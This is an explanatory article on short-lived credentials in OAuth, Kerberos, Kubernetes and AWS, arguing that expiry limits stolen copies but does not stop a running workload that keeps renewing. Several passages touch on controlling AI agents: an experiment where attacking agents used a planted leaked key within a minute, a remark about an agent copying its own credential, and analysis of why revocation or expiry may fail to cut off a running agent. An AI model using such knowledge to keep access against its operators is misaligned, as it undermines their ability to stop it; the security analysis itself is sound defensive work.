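# Short credential lifetimes: protection against theft, not a way to stop a running system

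## What is a short-lived credential, and who might be holding it?

A short-lived credential is a piece of data, such as a token or a certificate with its private key, that a program uses to prove its identity or permissions and that expires within minutes or hours of its creation. Programs need credentials, much as people need passwords, because a database or payment service receives requests from many callers over a network and has to tell them apart before it releases anything. The older method is a fixed key stored in a configuration file, and that key may stay valid for years. A short-lived credential expires by itself, and software replaces it.

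When a program uses a credential that expires every hour, the software around the program usually fetches a replacement before the old one expires, so the program keeps its access without anyone having to approve each renewal. This continues for as long as the program runs. Expiry does cut off a thief who has copied the credential to a place where no replacement arrives.

### One program calling one service

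A billing program that looks up customers' addresses in an address service is an example of a workload, which *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2025) defines as "a running instance of software executing for a specific purpose". The program acts under its own identity, not that of the employee who started it.

The billing program needs a credential to look up an address. It gets one from an issuer, the service that creates credentials and can refuse to create more. The address service is the verifier, which receives the credential with a request and accepts or rejects it. The issuer sets an expiry time for the credential. The time from issue to expiry is the credential's lifetime, which many product documents call its TTL (time to live).

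The billing program's own code seldom manages its credential. The runtime, which is the software around the workload (an agent on the machine, a metadata service, a client library), fetches the credential and puts it where the program can read it. Some time before the credential expires, the runtime fetches a replacement. This is called renewal, or sometimes refresh or rotation in product documents. Revocation makes a credential unusable before its expiry time, and normally requires a person's decision or a policy that someone wrote.

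### What a copy is worth

A bearer token is much more useful to a thief than some other credentials, because it works for whoever presents it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) is the standard for using such tokens under OAuth, a family of protocols by which a program obtains limited access to a web service, often on a user's behalf. It defines a bearer token as one that anyone who possesses it can use in the same ways, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. If the billing program's token ends up in a log file, anyone who reads the log can use it to fetch addresses, and the address service can't tell from the token alone whether the caller is the billing program.

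A credential tied to a private key is harder for a thief to use. Suppose the billing program has a certificate, a signed statement of its identity that it can show to anyone, and a private key that it never sends. On each new connection it signs some fresh data with the key, and the address service checks the signature against the certificate. An eavesdropper who has recorded the certificate can't use it without the key, so he has to get into the memory or storage of the machine where the program runs.

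Kerberos, a network authentication system, applies a similar idea with temporary shared keys. Its clients present a ticket together with a fresh record that only someone with the matching session key could produce. *Kerberos V5* (Neuman, 2005) therefore defines credentials as the ticket plus the session key. All such schemes make it harder to take a usable copy of the credentials, but they don't hinder the running program, which has the key.

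Verifiers also differ in whether they consult the issuer. A self-contained token carries the relevant facts, including its expiry time, under the issuer's signature, so the address service can check it offline with the issuer's public key and a clock. A handle is a string that refers to a record kept by the issuer, so the verifier may have to ask the issuer what it stands for. Lodderstedt (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Security*, a catalogue of threats to OAuth and defences against them, says that self-contained tokens perform and scale better where issuer and verifier run on different systems, but are harder to revoke. Revocation changes a record at the issuer, so a verifier that never contacts the issuer will keep accepting a stolen token until it expires, unless it learns of the revocation another way. A verifier that asks the issuer on every request can reject the token on the first request after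 it is revoked.

An offline check also depends on the verifier's clock. Neuman gives the usual tolerance between Kerberos hosts' clocks as around 5 minutes, and Lodderstedt notes that shorter lifetimes need closer synchronisation between issuer and verifier. A token may therefore be accepted for a few minutes more or less than its stated lifetime, which hardly matters if that lifetime is an hour but would matter a good deal if it were five minutes.

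### The running holder and the stolen copy

Two parties may have the same credential at once. The running holder is the workload the issuer gave it to, still running where its operators deployed it. A stolen copy is one that someone has taken somewhere the holder's runtime does not renew it. Both copies expire at the same time, but expiry affects them differently because the runtime renews only the holder's.

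Suppose the billing program's tokens last 60 minutes. The sample response in Jones and Hardt uses the same lifetime (3,600 seconds) and includes a second token for obtaining replacements. The runtime replaces each token after 48 minutes, which leaves 12 minutes to retry if the issuer is briefly unreachable. Twenty minutes after one token is issued, somebody copies it to a laptop elsewhere.

| Time | Billing program | Copy on the laptop |
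|---|---|---|
| 0 min | Receives token A, valid to minute 60 | None yet |
| 20 min | Works with A | Thief copies A, with 40 minutes left |
| 48 min | Receives token B, valid to minute 108 | Still works |
| 60 min | Works with B | Expires; the address service rejects it |
| 96 min | Receives token C, valid to minute 156 | Useless |
| 30 days | Receives its 900th replacement | Useless |

Renewing the token every 48 minutes means 30 renewals a day and 900 in 30 days, none of which requires a human decision. The runtime requests a new token, the issuer's software recognises the workload and signs the token, and the billing program reads it from the usual place. The thief's single copy expires 12 to 60 minutes after the theft, depending on how recently the runtime had fetched the token.

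Shortening the lifetime limits a thief more tightly but doesn't limit the legitimate holder, which can keep renewing. If tokens last 10 minutes and the billing program's runtime renews them every 8, a stolen copy works for at most 10 minutes. The runtime now makes 180 renewals a day, and the program runs as before. Even a late renewal doesn't necessarily cut the program off. Under the rules that Jones and Hardt set out, a service answers an expired token with an error, and the client may then request a new token and try again, so the program loses only one request.

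Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, also combines expiry with automatic renewal. D2iQ's *Service Account Tokens in Kubernetes v1.24* explains that expiry makes leaked tokens useless, and that the agent on each machine refreshes a running program's token as expiry approaches.

This timeline assumes that the thief took the token but not the means of getting another. A runtime gets replacements with something else, perhaps a long-term key, a special token used only for renewal, or the identity of the machine it runs on. Someone who steals that can fetch new credentials and keep his access beyond 60 minutes.

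### Why designers made credentials expire

Protection against theft was the stated purpose of short lifetimes from early on. Neuman explains that a Kerberos application may want a ticket that stays valid for a long time, but such a ticket is exposed to theft for just as long, and a thief could use it until it expired. If the client instead kept requesting new short-lived tickets, it would need constant access to its long-term secret key, which Neuman considers an even greater risk. Kerberos therefore offers renewable tickets, which he says serve to "mitigate the consequences of theft".

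A renewable Kerberos ticket has two expiry times, one for the current ticket and a later one that no renewal can pass. Before the first arrives, the client presents the ticket to the Key Distribution Center, the Kerberos issuer, which returns a new ticket with a new session key and a later expiry. At each renewal, the issuer may check a list of tickets reported stolen, and it refuses to renew any on the list. This check is useful because a thief who has both the ticket and its session key could otherwise try to renew it.

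The reasoning predates Neuman's 2005 text. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Renewable tickets* reproduces nearly the same words from RFC 1510, the 1993 specification that Neuman's text replaced. The passage does not treat the client's continued access as a problem. Renewal is meant to preserve that access, and MIT's own Kerberos documentation presents it as a convenience because the user gets new session keys without typing the password again. The exception is the distant expiry time, which stops everyone's renewals, including the rightful holder's.

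The reasoning in OAuth is much the same. Lodderstedt lists three threats that a short expiration time protects against: replay, where an attacker resends a captured token; leakage; and online guessing, where an attacker tries possible tokens against the live service. All three involve somebody who should never have had the token. Lodderstedt suggests lifetimes based on the risk of a leak, such as a few minutes for a payment and hours for reading a list of contacts. Jones and Hardt advise issuers to limit bearer tokens to an hour or less, again to reduce the impact of a leak.

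Recent work on AI agents makes much the same argument. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) lists missing limits on token lifetime among fourteen vulnerabilities, because a long-lived token gives an attacker more time to exploit a compromise. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent like any other workload and recommends short-lived credentials "to minimize the risk of credential theft". It is a proposal, not a finished standard, though its public record shows that by September 2026 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force had adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own. The proposal also calls for automatic renewal before expiry, and lists as a benefit that this removes the risk of downtime from an expired credential. Expiry should therefore never interrupt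 a working agent in a deployment that follows this advice.

Short lifetimes have a second purpose in the OAuth literature, and it is the best support for the idea that expiry also controls the holder. Lodderstedt describes a client with two tokens: a short-lived access token, which it shows to the service, and a long-lived refresh token, which it sends only to the issuer to obtain the next access token. The issuer can revoke the refresh token at any time. The client then loses access when its current access token expires, so Lodderstedt recommends short-lived access tokens where timely revocation is a high priority. Revocation does end a running holder's access, and the lifetime only determines how long that takes. In the billing example, if the issuer refused to issue any more tokens from minute 30, token A would still work until minute 60.

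Kasselman and colleagues write that short-lived credentials provide "an alternative to explicit revocation mechanisms". This is true of a stolen copy, which expires even if nobody notices the theft, but it is true of a running agent only if something stops the renewals. They do want the issuer to assess the agent's software and surroundings whenever it issues or renews a credential, so a renewal can fail. But an agent running unaltered on the machine where it belongs will normally pass such an assessment, even if its operator has decided that it should stop. Unless the operator tells the issuer about that decision, the issuer will keep renewing the credential.

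## How much does a short lifetime protect against a stolen copy?

A stolen copy works until it expires, so how long a thief can use it depends on the lifetime the issuer sets, L, and on how early the runtime renews. The runtime replaces each credential after a fraction f of its lifetime. In the billing example, L is 60 minutes and f is 0.8, so the runtime renews each credential 48 minutes after it is issued.

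Suppose a thief copies the token the billing program is using at a random moment. The token's age is equally likely to be anything from zero to fL, and the time left on it is L minus its age. The thief gets the full L if the runtime has just fetched the token and (1 − f)L if the runtime is about to replace it, so the average is (1 − f/2)L. For the billing program, this gives the 12 to 60 minutes shown in the earlier timeline, with an average of 36. The calculation is the same whoever makes the copy, including an AI agent copying its own credential.

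The lifetime matters more here than the moment of renewal. Halving L halves all three figures, whereas changing f only moves the average between L/2 and L. Renewing later leaves a thief less time, but it also shortens the time the runtime has to retry when the issuer is unreachable, which is (1 − f)L. An operator who renews hour-long tokens at the halfway point can tolerate a 30-minute outage, but a thief then has at least 30 minutes, and 45 on average. With five-minute tokens renewed at 80%, the runtime has one minute to retry.

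### From minutes to damage

Multiplying the window by the maximum request rate gives the most requests a thief can make. If the address service accepts ten requests a second from one caller, he can make 21,600 lookups in 36 minutes or 36,000 in an hour. With a key that never expires, he can make 864,000 a day until somebody revokes it.

The same calculation can estimate the financial loss. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild*, an article from the security company Entro, cites an estimate that an undetected attacker running AI models on a victim's cloud account could cost the victim over $46,000 a day. At that rate, an average stolen token from the billing example would cost about $1,150. The estimate is second-hand and comes from a company that sells protection, so it is best treated as an illustration.

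GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, calculates that a token valid for 15 minutes has a maximum exposure 8,640 times shorter than a key valid for 90 days. But harm doesn't always grow with time. If the company has 20,000 customers, a thief making ten lookups a second can copy the whole address list in 33 minutes. An average stolen token lasts long enough for that, and a permanent key would gain him little more. A thief with a credential that can delete a database may need only one request. Expiry limits damage best when the damage accumulates, such as when a thief runs up a cloud bill or keeps reading new messages.

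### How fast do thieves act?

Several security companies have tried to measure how soon a stolen key gets used by leaking working keys on purpose. For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), Codatus put a live key for Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, in each of 75 private GitHub repositories. It then made each repository public for one of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories in each group. The earliest use came after 6 minutes, and most first visits came at around 8. No outsider reached the repositories that were public for only a minute. Cabra describes a similar test in which Entro's researchers left AWS keys on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. On average, someone first tried to use a key after 17 minutes, and the fastest attempt came after 9.

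Other tests have given quite different times. ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports that the firm Cybenari saw a leaked credential used after 127 seconds on GitHub, 119 seconds on PyPI (a public library of Python packages) and 60 seconds on npm, its JavaScript counterpart. But Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024) describes a test by Clutch Security in which attackers took several hours to use keys on PyPI and one to five days on sites such as GitLab and Reddit. Attackers seem to use keys leaked on GitHub within minutes, but the evidence for the other sites is too inconsistent to give one figure.

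Also, the first visitor may not be a thief. Of the 139 outside uses that Codatus logged, 126 came from a single operation that only checked whether the keys worked, and five came from a host that went on to explore the account. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, posted AWS keys on GitHub and received alerts within minutes, but almost all the attempts came from one company. The visitors in Entro's test look more like attackers, because they checked what the account was spending and which AI models it could use, then tried hundreds of times to run those models.

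AI agents may use a stolen key within a minute of getting it. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, had a group of agents attack a mock records service in Google's cloud. A debugging page on the service returned a planted key, and a gateway in front of the service blocked any agent that used it. In one run, three of the five attacking agents used the key 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the service returned it. These timings come from a single run against one artificial target, and they partly reflect the speed of the experimenter's own computer, which ran the agents' small model (9.7 billion parameters). The agents were not capable attackers, since all 90 of their attempts to export records went to an address that didn't exist. In a different run, a legitimate agent used the planted key even though it already had the correct one, so use of a leaked key isn't necessarily theft.

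If a thief first uses the copy after a delay d, it is certain to work if d is less than (1 − f)L and cannot work if d is more than L. For delays in between, the chance that it works is (L − d)/(fL). The table applies this to three of the measured delays, with renewal at 80% of the lifetime.

| Lifetime | Time left on the copy | Average | Works after 59 s | Works after 8 min | Works after 17 min |
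|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 12–60 s | 36 s | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 min | 1–5 min | 3 min | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 min | 3–15 min | 9 min | 100% | 58% | 0% |
| 60 min | 12–60 min | 36 min | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 24 h | 4.8–24 h | 14.4 h | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No expiry | No limit | No limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An hour-long token would therefore usually still be working when the scanners on GitHub found it. A five-minute token would have expired before a typical first visit in the Codatus test, but all three of Ghifiardi's agents would have been fast enough. The table somewhat overstates the thief's chances, because the delays in the leak tests run from the moment of publication. Either token would already have expired if it had sat in a log file for an afternoon before anyone published the file.

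### The defenders' reply: nobody notices

An hour-long token may offer little protection against an attacker who can act within a minute. Defenders of short lifetimes can still argue that the token expires even if nobody knows about the theft. GitGuardian makes roughly this argument when it writes that expiry often contains an incident while formal revocation is slow or systems enforce it inconsistently. The benefit depends on how slowly people otherwise deal with leaks, and the evidence on that is considerably stronger than the evidence on how quickly thieves act.

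*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about 10 million websites for exposed keys, using a crawl from September 2025, and found 1,748 that still worked, for 14 services including AWS, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. Older crawls showed that these keys had been public for 12 months on average and for up to 60 months, which was as far back as the search went. The typical leaked key probably lasts less than a year, because the study counted only keys that still worked in September 2025 and left out those their owners had already revoked.

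That selection doesn't affect what happened next. Demir and colleagues emailed the owners and then tested the keys every day for two weeks. The number of keys exposed on the websites fell by half, but the number of working keys fell only about 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After 172 days, 660 still worked. The emails reached about 71% of the affected sites, so some owners never got the message. Others seem to have deleted the key from the page but left it valid, so copies in caches and archives would still work.

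GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Of the credentials that the company found working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked when it retested them in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026. For credentials found in 2025, it puts the share still working at 77%. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in alarming figures, but its explanation is plausible: teams have copied the same key into build systems and container images, and they fear that replacing it will break something. A program whose runtime replaces its credential every 48 minutes doesn't have this problem.

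Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches gives a less extreme figure, a median of 94 days to deal with secrets leaked in a GitHub repository (ASIS, *Verizon 2025 DBIR*, 2025). GitGuardian gives the sample size as 141. At ten requests a second, a thief could make about 81 million requests in 94 days, compared with 36,000 during the life of a one-hour token.

Automated responses are faster but can still take hours. In the Codatus test, GitHub's scanner reported the exposed keys to AWS, which restricted them 4.5 to 9 hours after exposure. A one-hour token would have expired hours earlier. Short lifetimes also help when copies spread beyond the owner's reach, because an expired token is harmless wherever it has been copied. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) identifies 520 skills (add-on packages for AI agents) that leaked credentials. In 107 cases the owners removed credentials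 from their repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are independent copies of a repository.

### A thief who stays

All of this assumes that the thief copies the credential only once. If he can get back to where the runtime stores it, he can copy the replacement too. In the billing example, a newly copied token always has at least 12 minutes left, so a thief who copies it every 12 minutes always has a valid one. If the operator cuts the lifetime to 10 minutes, the thief has to copy it every two minutes, which a script can easily do.

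If an attacker can keep copying new credentials from a machine, a short lifetime limits only how long he has access after he is removed. If each credential lasts an hour and the operators remove him after 30 days, his last copy works for at most another hour. That is still useful, since a permanent key would keep working after the clean-up. But a shorter lifetime would reduce only that last hour.

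*OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications*, an Internet Engineering Task Force guide for web programs that run in the user's browser, addresses the same problem with malicious scripts. An earlier draft treats a single theft of tokens and persistent theft as separate scenarios. It also describes scripts that obtain new tokens of their own, and scripts that send their requests through the user's browser. In that last case the attacker doesn't need a copy, because the running program that holds the credential makes the requests for him, and the runtime keeps renewing that credential.

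### Trading a short credential for a longer one

A thief can also use a short-lived credential to gain access that outlasts it. One of the AWS credentials that Demir and colleagues found belonged to a bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. It gave full access to several services, including Secrets Manager, where AWS customers store passwords and other keys. That credential was exposed on a public web page, but a 15-minute credential with the same permissions would have been nearly as dangerous. A thief could read the stored passwords in the first minute and use them until their owners changed them. The GitHub tokens in the same study offer other routes to lasting access. Twenty of them let the holder change the automated workflows that build and release software, and 13 let the holder administer entire organisations.

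Whether a thief can use a stolen credential to get a better one depends on what the credential permits, and very little on its lifetime. The billing program's token can't be used this way because it can only look up addresses. GitGuardian gives similar advice for AI agents that work for hours. It suggests lifetimes of one to six hours for some stages, but recommends a separate, narrow credential for each stage or tool, and says that dividing up access improves security more than the lifetime alone does.

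### Tying the credential to a key

A stolen short-lived token works until it expires, but a thief can't use a credential tied to a private key without also having the key. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* extends this protection from certificates to OAuth tokens. The issuer ties each token to the client's public key, and the client sends a newly signed proof with every request.

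DPoP ties a token to its sender, so someone who finds the billing program's token in a log can't use it at all, rather than having 36 minutes on average. It also covers the longer-lived refresh tokens, which matters more. Adoption is uneven. According to WorkOS, which sells login software, the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorised request, while the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools, only recommends tying tokens to their senders.

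A key helps much less against an intruder who controls the holder's software. De Ryck's *Breaking and securing OAuth 2.0 in frontends* describes an attacker who has taken over a web application in the user's browser. The attacker starts a new authorisation in an embedded frame, collects the resulting code and exchanges it for new tokens. Because he makes the request, he can supply proofs from his own key, and the issuer ties the new tokens to that key.

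An intruder on the billing program's machine has similar options. He may be able to read the private key, or to request a credential in the program's name with a key he made himself. If the private key can't be copied out of the special hardware that holds it, and the issuer accepts no other key from the program, he needs access to the machine for each new signature. The operators can then cut him off by removing him from the machine, without waiting up to an hour for his last token to expire.

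## What happens to a Kubernetes token while its pod keeps running?

Kubernetes gives each program a token with a nominal lifetime of about an hour, and replaces it about every 48 minutes for as long as the program runs. It runs programs in pods, which are groups of one or more containers that share a machine, called a node. An agent on each node, the kubelet, starts the node's pods and supplies their tokens. People and programs use the API server to read and change the state of the cluster (all the nodes and everything on them).

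A pod acts under a service account, an identity that Kubernetes keeps for programs rather than people. The token proves this identity to the API server, which both issues and verifies the token. Suppose the billing program now runs in a pod and asks the API server where to find the address service in the cluster.

### How the kubelet renews the token

By default, the API server adds a projected volume to each new pod, according to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*. A projected volume is a directory that Kubernetes fills from several sources. This one holds the token, the certificates the program needs to recognise the real API server, and the name of the part of the cluster the pod belongs to. The volume's definition requests a token lifetime of 3,607 seconds (an hour and seven seconds).

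The kubelet then uses its own credentials to request a token from the API server on the pod's behalf. It may request tokens only for pods on its own node. The API server signs a token that contains the pod's name and unique ID as well as the service account's, which binds the token to that one pod. The kubelet writes the token to a file in the volume, where the billing program reads it.

The kubelet requests a replacement once the token has passed 80% of its lifetime or is more than 24 hours old, according to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*. For the default token, 80% is 48 minutes and 6 seconds. The 24-hour limit only matters for tokens that last longer than 30 hours. If an operator requests a week-long token, the kubelet replaces it daily, but a stolen copy stays valid for at least six days after the theft.

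If a renewal fails, the kubelet logs an error and keeps using the old token while it is valid, according to the kubelet's code documentation on pkg.go.dev. With the default request, the kubelet has about 12 minutes to try again before the old token expires. An API server outage matters less here than an issuer's outage would elsewhere, because a program can't use its token with the API server while it is down.

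The program also has to read the new file. The Kubernetes documentation suggests that reloading it every five minutes is often enough. That works for the default token, since the old one stays valid for 12 minutes after the kubelet replaces it. It wouldn't always work for a ten-minute token, the shortest that Kubernetes allows. The kubelet replaces such a token after eight minutes, so a program that reloaded the file just before then would use an expired token for almost three minutes. Most programs leave the reloading to a client library. The Go library, in a copy of its source code from NetApp (2024), reloads the token from the file periodically, at an interval that its programmers based on the kubelet's timing.

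Kubernetes has extended the same arrangement to certificates. Pod certificates became a stable feature in v1.37, released in August (Kubernetes, 2026). A controller issues and refreshes certificates for eligible pods, which read them from a projected volume.

### Why Kubernetes stopped using permanent tokens

Kubernetes' *Bound Service Account Tokens* (2019), a proposal also known as KEP-1205, gives the developers' reasons for this design. Kubernetes already gave programs tokens, but those tokens had no expiry time. According to KEP-1205, a compromised token worked for as long as its service account existed. D2iQ describes the tokens less exactly, as valid forever.

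KEP-1205 lists two other security problems. The old tokens didn't specify an intended recipient, so any service that received one could use it to impersonate the sender elsewhere. Kubernetes also stored each token in a Secret, an object for confidential data, and delivered it to nodes from there. Any component that could read a service account's Secrets was therefore at least as powerful as the account itself. The remaining problem was scale, because every service account needed its own Secret.

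As with Kerberos and OAuth, the concern is misuse by someone other than the rightful program. The proposal's test plan includes a test that programs in the cluster keep working when the kubelet replaces their tokens. A change that made expiry cut off a correctly written program would fail that test.

Some permanent tokens still exist. Kubernetes stopped creating them automatically in v1.24, as Kubernetes' *Reduction of Secret-based Service Account Tokens* (2021) had proposed. By default, later versions mark an old automatically created token invalid after a year without use and delete it after another year without use. An operator can still create a permanent token by hand.

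### Ending the token by deleting the pod

An operator who no longer trusts a pod's token can't cancel that token alone. The Kubernetes documentation says there is "no specific mechanism to invalidate" a token issued this way, and suggests deleting the pod, which makes its tokens invalid. The API server keeps no central record of the tokens it has issued, so it has no entry to mark as revoked. When it receives a pod's token, it checks whether the pod and the service account still exist.

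So the operator ends the credential by stopping the workload, and not the other way round.

Suppose the operator deletes the billing program's pod at 12:00:00, giving the program a grace period of 30 seconds to finish its work. Kubernetes marks the pod with a deletion timestamp, which is normally the time of the request plus the grace period, in this case 12:00:30. The API server starts rejecting the token 60 seconds after that timestamp, at 12:01:30. If Kubernetes removes its record of the pod sooner, for instance because the program exits early, the API server rejects the token as soon as the record is gone.

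The address service may behave differently. Suppose it runs outside the cluster and the operator has given the pod a second token for it, with a lifetime of exactly one hour. The service checks this token offline. The kubelet last renewed the token at 11:40:00.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:40:00 | The kubelet fetches the token for the address service |
| 12:00:00 | The operator deletes the pod |
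| 12:00:30 | The grace period ends, and the kubelet kills the program if it is still running |
| 12:01:30 | The API server refuses the pod's tokens from now at the latest |
| 12:40:00 | The token for the address service expires, and the address service refuses it |

A copy of the second token therefore works for 40 minutes after the deletion, even though its program is gone. If the kubelet had renewed the token just before the deletion, the copy would work for an hour. The address service could avoid this by submitting each token to the API server for review, which the Kubernetes documentation requires of any service that needs to know whether the pod still exists. The address service would then also refuse the token from 12:01:30.

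Deleting a pod may stop the program only briefly. Operators often tell Kubernetes to keep a certain number of copies of a program running, and a controller then replaces any pod that disappears. The replacement has a new ID and its own token, so the billing program regains access, perhaps within seconds, even though the old token remains invalid. To keep the program stopped, the operator also has to set the number of copies to zero or delete the instruction to run them.

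### Cancelling tokens while the pod runs

To revoke a short-lived token early, the operator can also delete its service account and create it again, as the Kubernetes documentation advises. The new account has a new ID, so every token that the API server issued for the old one stops working. This affects all the pods that use the account, including any whose access the operator did not want to revoke.

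Re-creating the service account is a good way to cancel stolen copies of a token. It also cuts off the running program, but possibly not for long, because a pod refers to its service account by name. Once an account with the same name exists, the kubelet's next request should get a working token. For a default token, that request is at most about 48 minutes away.

If the operator deletes the account and leaves it deleted, the kubelet can't get a new token, because it has to request one through the account. The program would then keep running without access to the API server. But this won't work with the "default" account, which pods use unless someone chooses another. A controller ensures that every active namespace has a "default" account, so it will create a new one.

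Kubernetes can also bind a token to a Secret instead of a pod, so that deleting the Secret revokes the token but leaves the program running. An operator who wants this would have to issue and deliver the token themselves, because under KEP-1205 the API server requires the kubelet's tokens to be bound to pods.

### The hour that may last a year

The default token is nominally valid for an hour, but it often works for a year. KEP-1205's developers knew that many client libraries read the token once and never reloaded it, because the old tokens never expired. Programs using those libraries would have stopped working if the new tokens had expired after an hour, so the developers added a temporary extension. When the API server receives the default request, it issues a token that is valid for a year and records the requested expiry time in a field called "warnafter". It reports only the requested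 lifetime to the kubelet, so the kubelet renews the token on the usual schedule.

This also explains the odd figure of 3,607 seconds. KEP-1205 called for a fixed period between one and two hours that wasn't a common choice, so that the API server could recognise the default request. A token that an operator requests for two hours lasts two hours.

The temporary extension is still on by default. Kubernetes' *Feature Gates*, the command reference for v1.36, lists `--service-account-extend-token-expiration` with a default of true, 14 versions after the new tokens became stable. According to the same reference, the extension ignores the cluster's own maximum token lifetime. Kubernetes (2026) announced in April 2026 that token signing by an external system had become stable in v1.36. This option also supports extended expiry, though the external system can impose a lower maximum.

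The Kubernetes documentation includes a sample token for CoreDNS, the program that looks up names inside a cluster. Its warnafter time is 3,607 seconds after the token was issued, but its expiry time is exactly 365 days after.

| Default token | Extension off | Extension on (default) |
|---|---|---|
| Kubelet replaces it after | 48 min | 48 min |
| Time left on a stolen copy while the pod exists | 12–60 min | About 365 days |
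| Tokens still valid after the pod has run for 30 days | 1 or 2 | About 900 |
| A program that never rereads the file fails after | 60 min | 365 days |
| API server refuses it after a deletion at 12:00:00 | By 12:01:30 | By 12:01:30 |

The extension makes no difference to a program that rereads its token file, but it greatly helps a thief, because renewal gives the pod a new token without cancelling the old one. A token found in a month-old log file is useless if the extension is off. If the extension is on and the pod is still running, that token still works, and so does every other token the kubelet has fetched for it since the pod started.

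The cluster's main protection is then the token's binding to its pod. If a team releases a new version every week and replaces its pods each time, a stolen token works for a week at most. A token stolen from CoreDNS could work for months, because CoreDNS may run in the same pod for that long. The binding also helps only when the service verifying the token checks it. The default token names the API server as its intended recipient, so an outside service ought to reject it. But a service that ignores the intended recipient and checks tokens offline could keep accepting the token for the rest of its one-year lifetime, even after the operator has deleted the pod.

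If a program presents a token after the time in its warnafter field, the API server increases a counter of stale tokens and adds a note to its audit log. This is meant to find programs with outdated libraries, but in a cluster where every program rereads its token file, a stale token would be a fairly good sign of theft. An operator would have to be watching for it, and a thief who used the token within its first hour wouldn't trigger the warning.

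Operators can turn the extension off. The security company Tenable recommends this in its catalogue of checks, because a lost or stolen credential could otherwise stay valid for a long time. That seems right if every program in the cluster reloads its token, but any program that doesn't will lose access to the Kubernetes API when its first token expires.

### The program that keeps its first token

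Suppose the operator turns the extension off, and the billing program uses an old library that reads the token at startup and keeps it in memory. The pod starts at 09:00:00 with token A. At 09:48:06 the kubelet writes token B to the file, but the program keeps using A. At 10:00:07 token A expires and the API server starts rejecting the program's requests, even though the file contains a valid token.

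Here expiry does end a running program's access, but only by accident. The operator never decided to cut the program off, and the API server would still issue tokens to the pod. If the container restarts at 10:05:00, the program reads token B and works for another 43 minutes. Even without a restart, the program can continue any work that doesn't need the API server, and it can keep using the address service if it handles that service's token properly.

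With the extension on, the same program would fail a year after its pod started. Somebody will usually have replaced the pod by then, so the fault may never appear. If it did, few people would connect it with a token the pod received 12 months earlier.

KEP-1205 treats this failure as a fault to find and repair. It tells operators to update their libraries before they adopt the new tokens, and lists the earliest versions that reload the file, including 0.15.7 for Go, 12.0.0 for Python and 9.0.0 for Java. Operators who can't find every affected program in advance can leave the extension on, use the stale-token records to find the rest, and turn the extension off after fixing them. Cloud companies passed on similar warnings. For example, Huawei Cloud's *Service Account Token Security Improvement* (2022) told customers that an outdated client might fail to reload its credential.

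An operator therefore can't rely on the fault to stop a program. The fault disappears when a programmer updates the library, usually for an unrelated reason, and the program then picks up each new token within minutes of the kubelet writing it.

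## When cloud credentials are revoked, who loses access: the thief or the machine?

The thief and the machine both lose access at first, because they hold the same credentials, but the machine regains it once it gets new ones. On AWS this can take almost six hours if nobody intervenes. The delay is inconvenient for an operator who wants to lock out a thief and keep the machine working. An operator who wants to stop the machine can't rely on revocation alone, because the machine regains access by itself.

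Kubernetes ties a token to a pod, so an operator can cancel the token by deleting the pod. AWS instead lets the operator change the credentials' permissions while the machine keeps running.

### How a machine on AWS gets its credentials

Suppose the billing program now runs on an EC2 instance, a virtual machine rented from AWS, and reads invoices from S3, AWS's storage service. The operator assigns the machine a role, an identity with its own permissions that many machines can share. A record called an instance profile links the role to the machine.

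The program gets the role's credentials from the instance metadata service, which AWS provides at a fixed address that programs on the machine can reach. The response contains an access key, a secret key for signing requests, a session token and an expiry time. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* says that AWS automatically makes new credentials available at least five minutes before the old ones expire. *Exploring AWS IAM role & instance profile quirks*, an article from the security company Uptycs, says that the credentials last six hours.

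AWS's client libraries fetch the credentials without any code from the programmer and keep them in memory. Boto, the Python library, doesn't look for new credentials until 15 minutes before the old ones expire (Mogull, 2023, *Containing Compromised EC2 Credentials Without (Hopefully) Breaking Things*).

AWS notes that any process on the machine can request the role's credentials. An attacker can therefore copy them by running one command there, or by tricking a web program on the machine into fetching the metadata service's response. Signing requests with a secret key doesn't prevent this, because the response includes the secret key. The stolen credentials work from outside AWS for up to six hours, so an operator who discovers a theft has good reason not to wait for them to expire.

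### Why AWS can refuse credentials that haven't expired

AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that these credentials stay valid until they expire and "cannot be revoked". But AWS keeps the role's permissions separately, in policies that it evaluates at every request, so if the operator changes a policy, the change also applies to credentials that AWS has already issued.

When the billing program requests an invoice from S3, AWS checks that the credentials are genuine and unexpired, and then checks what the role is currently allowed to do. If a policy now denies the request, AWS refuses it, even though the credentials are still valid. The address service in the Kubernetes example couldn't do this because it checked tokens offline.

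A policy change may take a few minutes to have an effect, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. The operator also has to make the right change. An S3 storage area can have its own policy that gives the role access, so deleting the permissions in the role's policy may leave that access in place. A rule in the role's policy that explicitly denies the action overrides it. (The same AWS page tells operators to add a deny rule to the resource's policy as well.)

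### Denying everything issued before 11:00

AWS has a "Revoke active sessions" button for cancelling stolen credentials. A session is the use of a role under one set of temporary credentials. As AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains, the button attaches a policy named AWSRevokeOlderSessions to the role. The policy denies every action if the credentials' issue time (aws:TokenIssueTime) is earlier than a cut-off.

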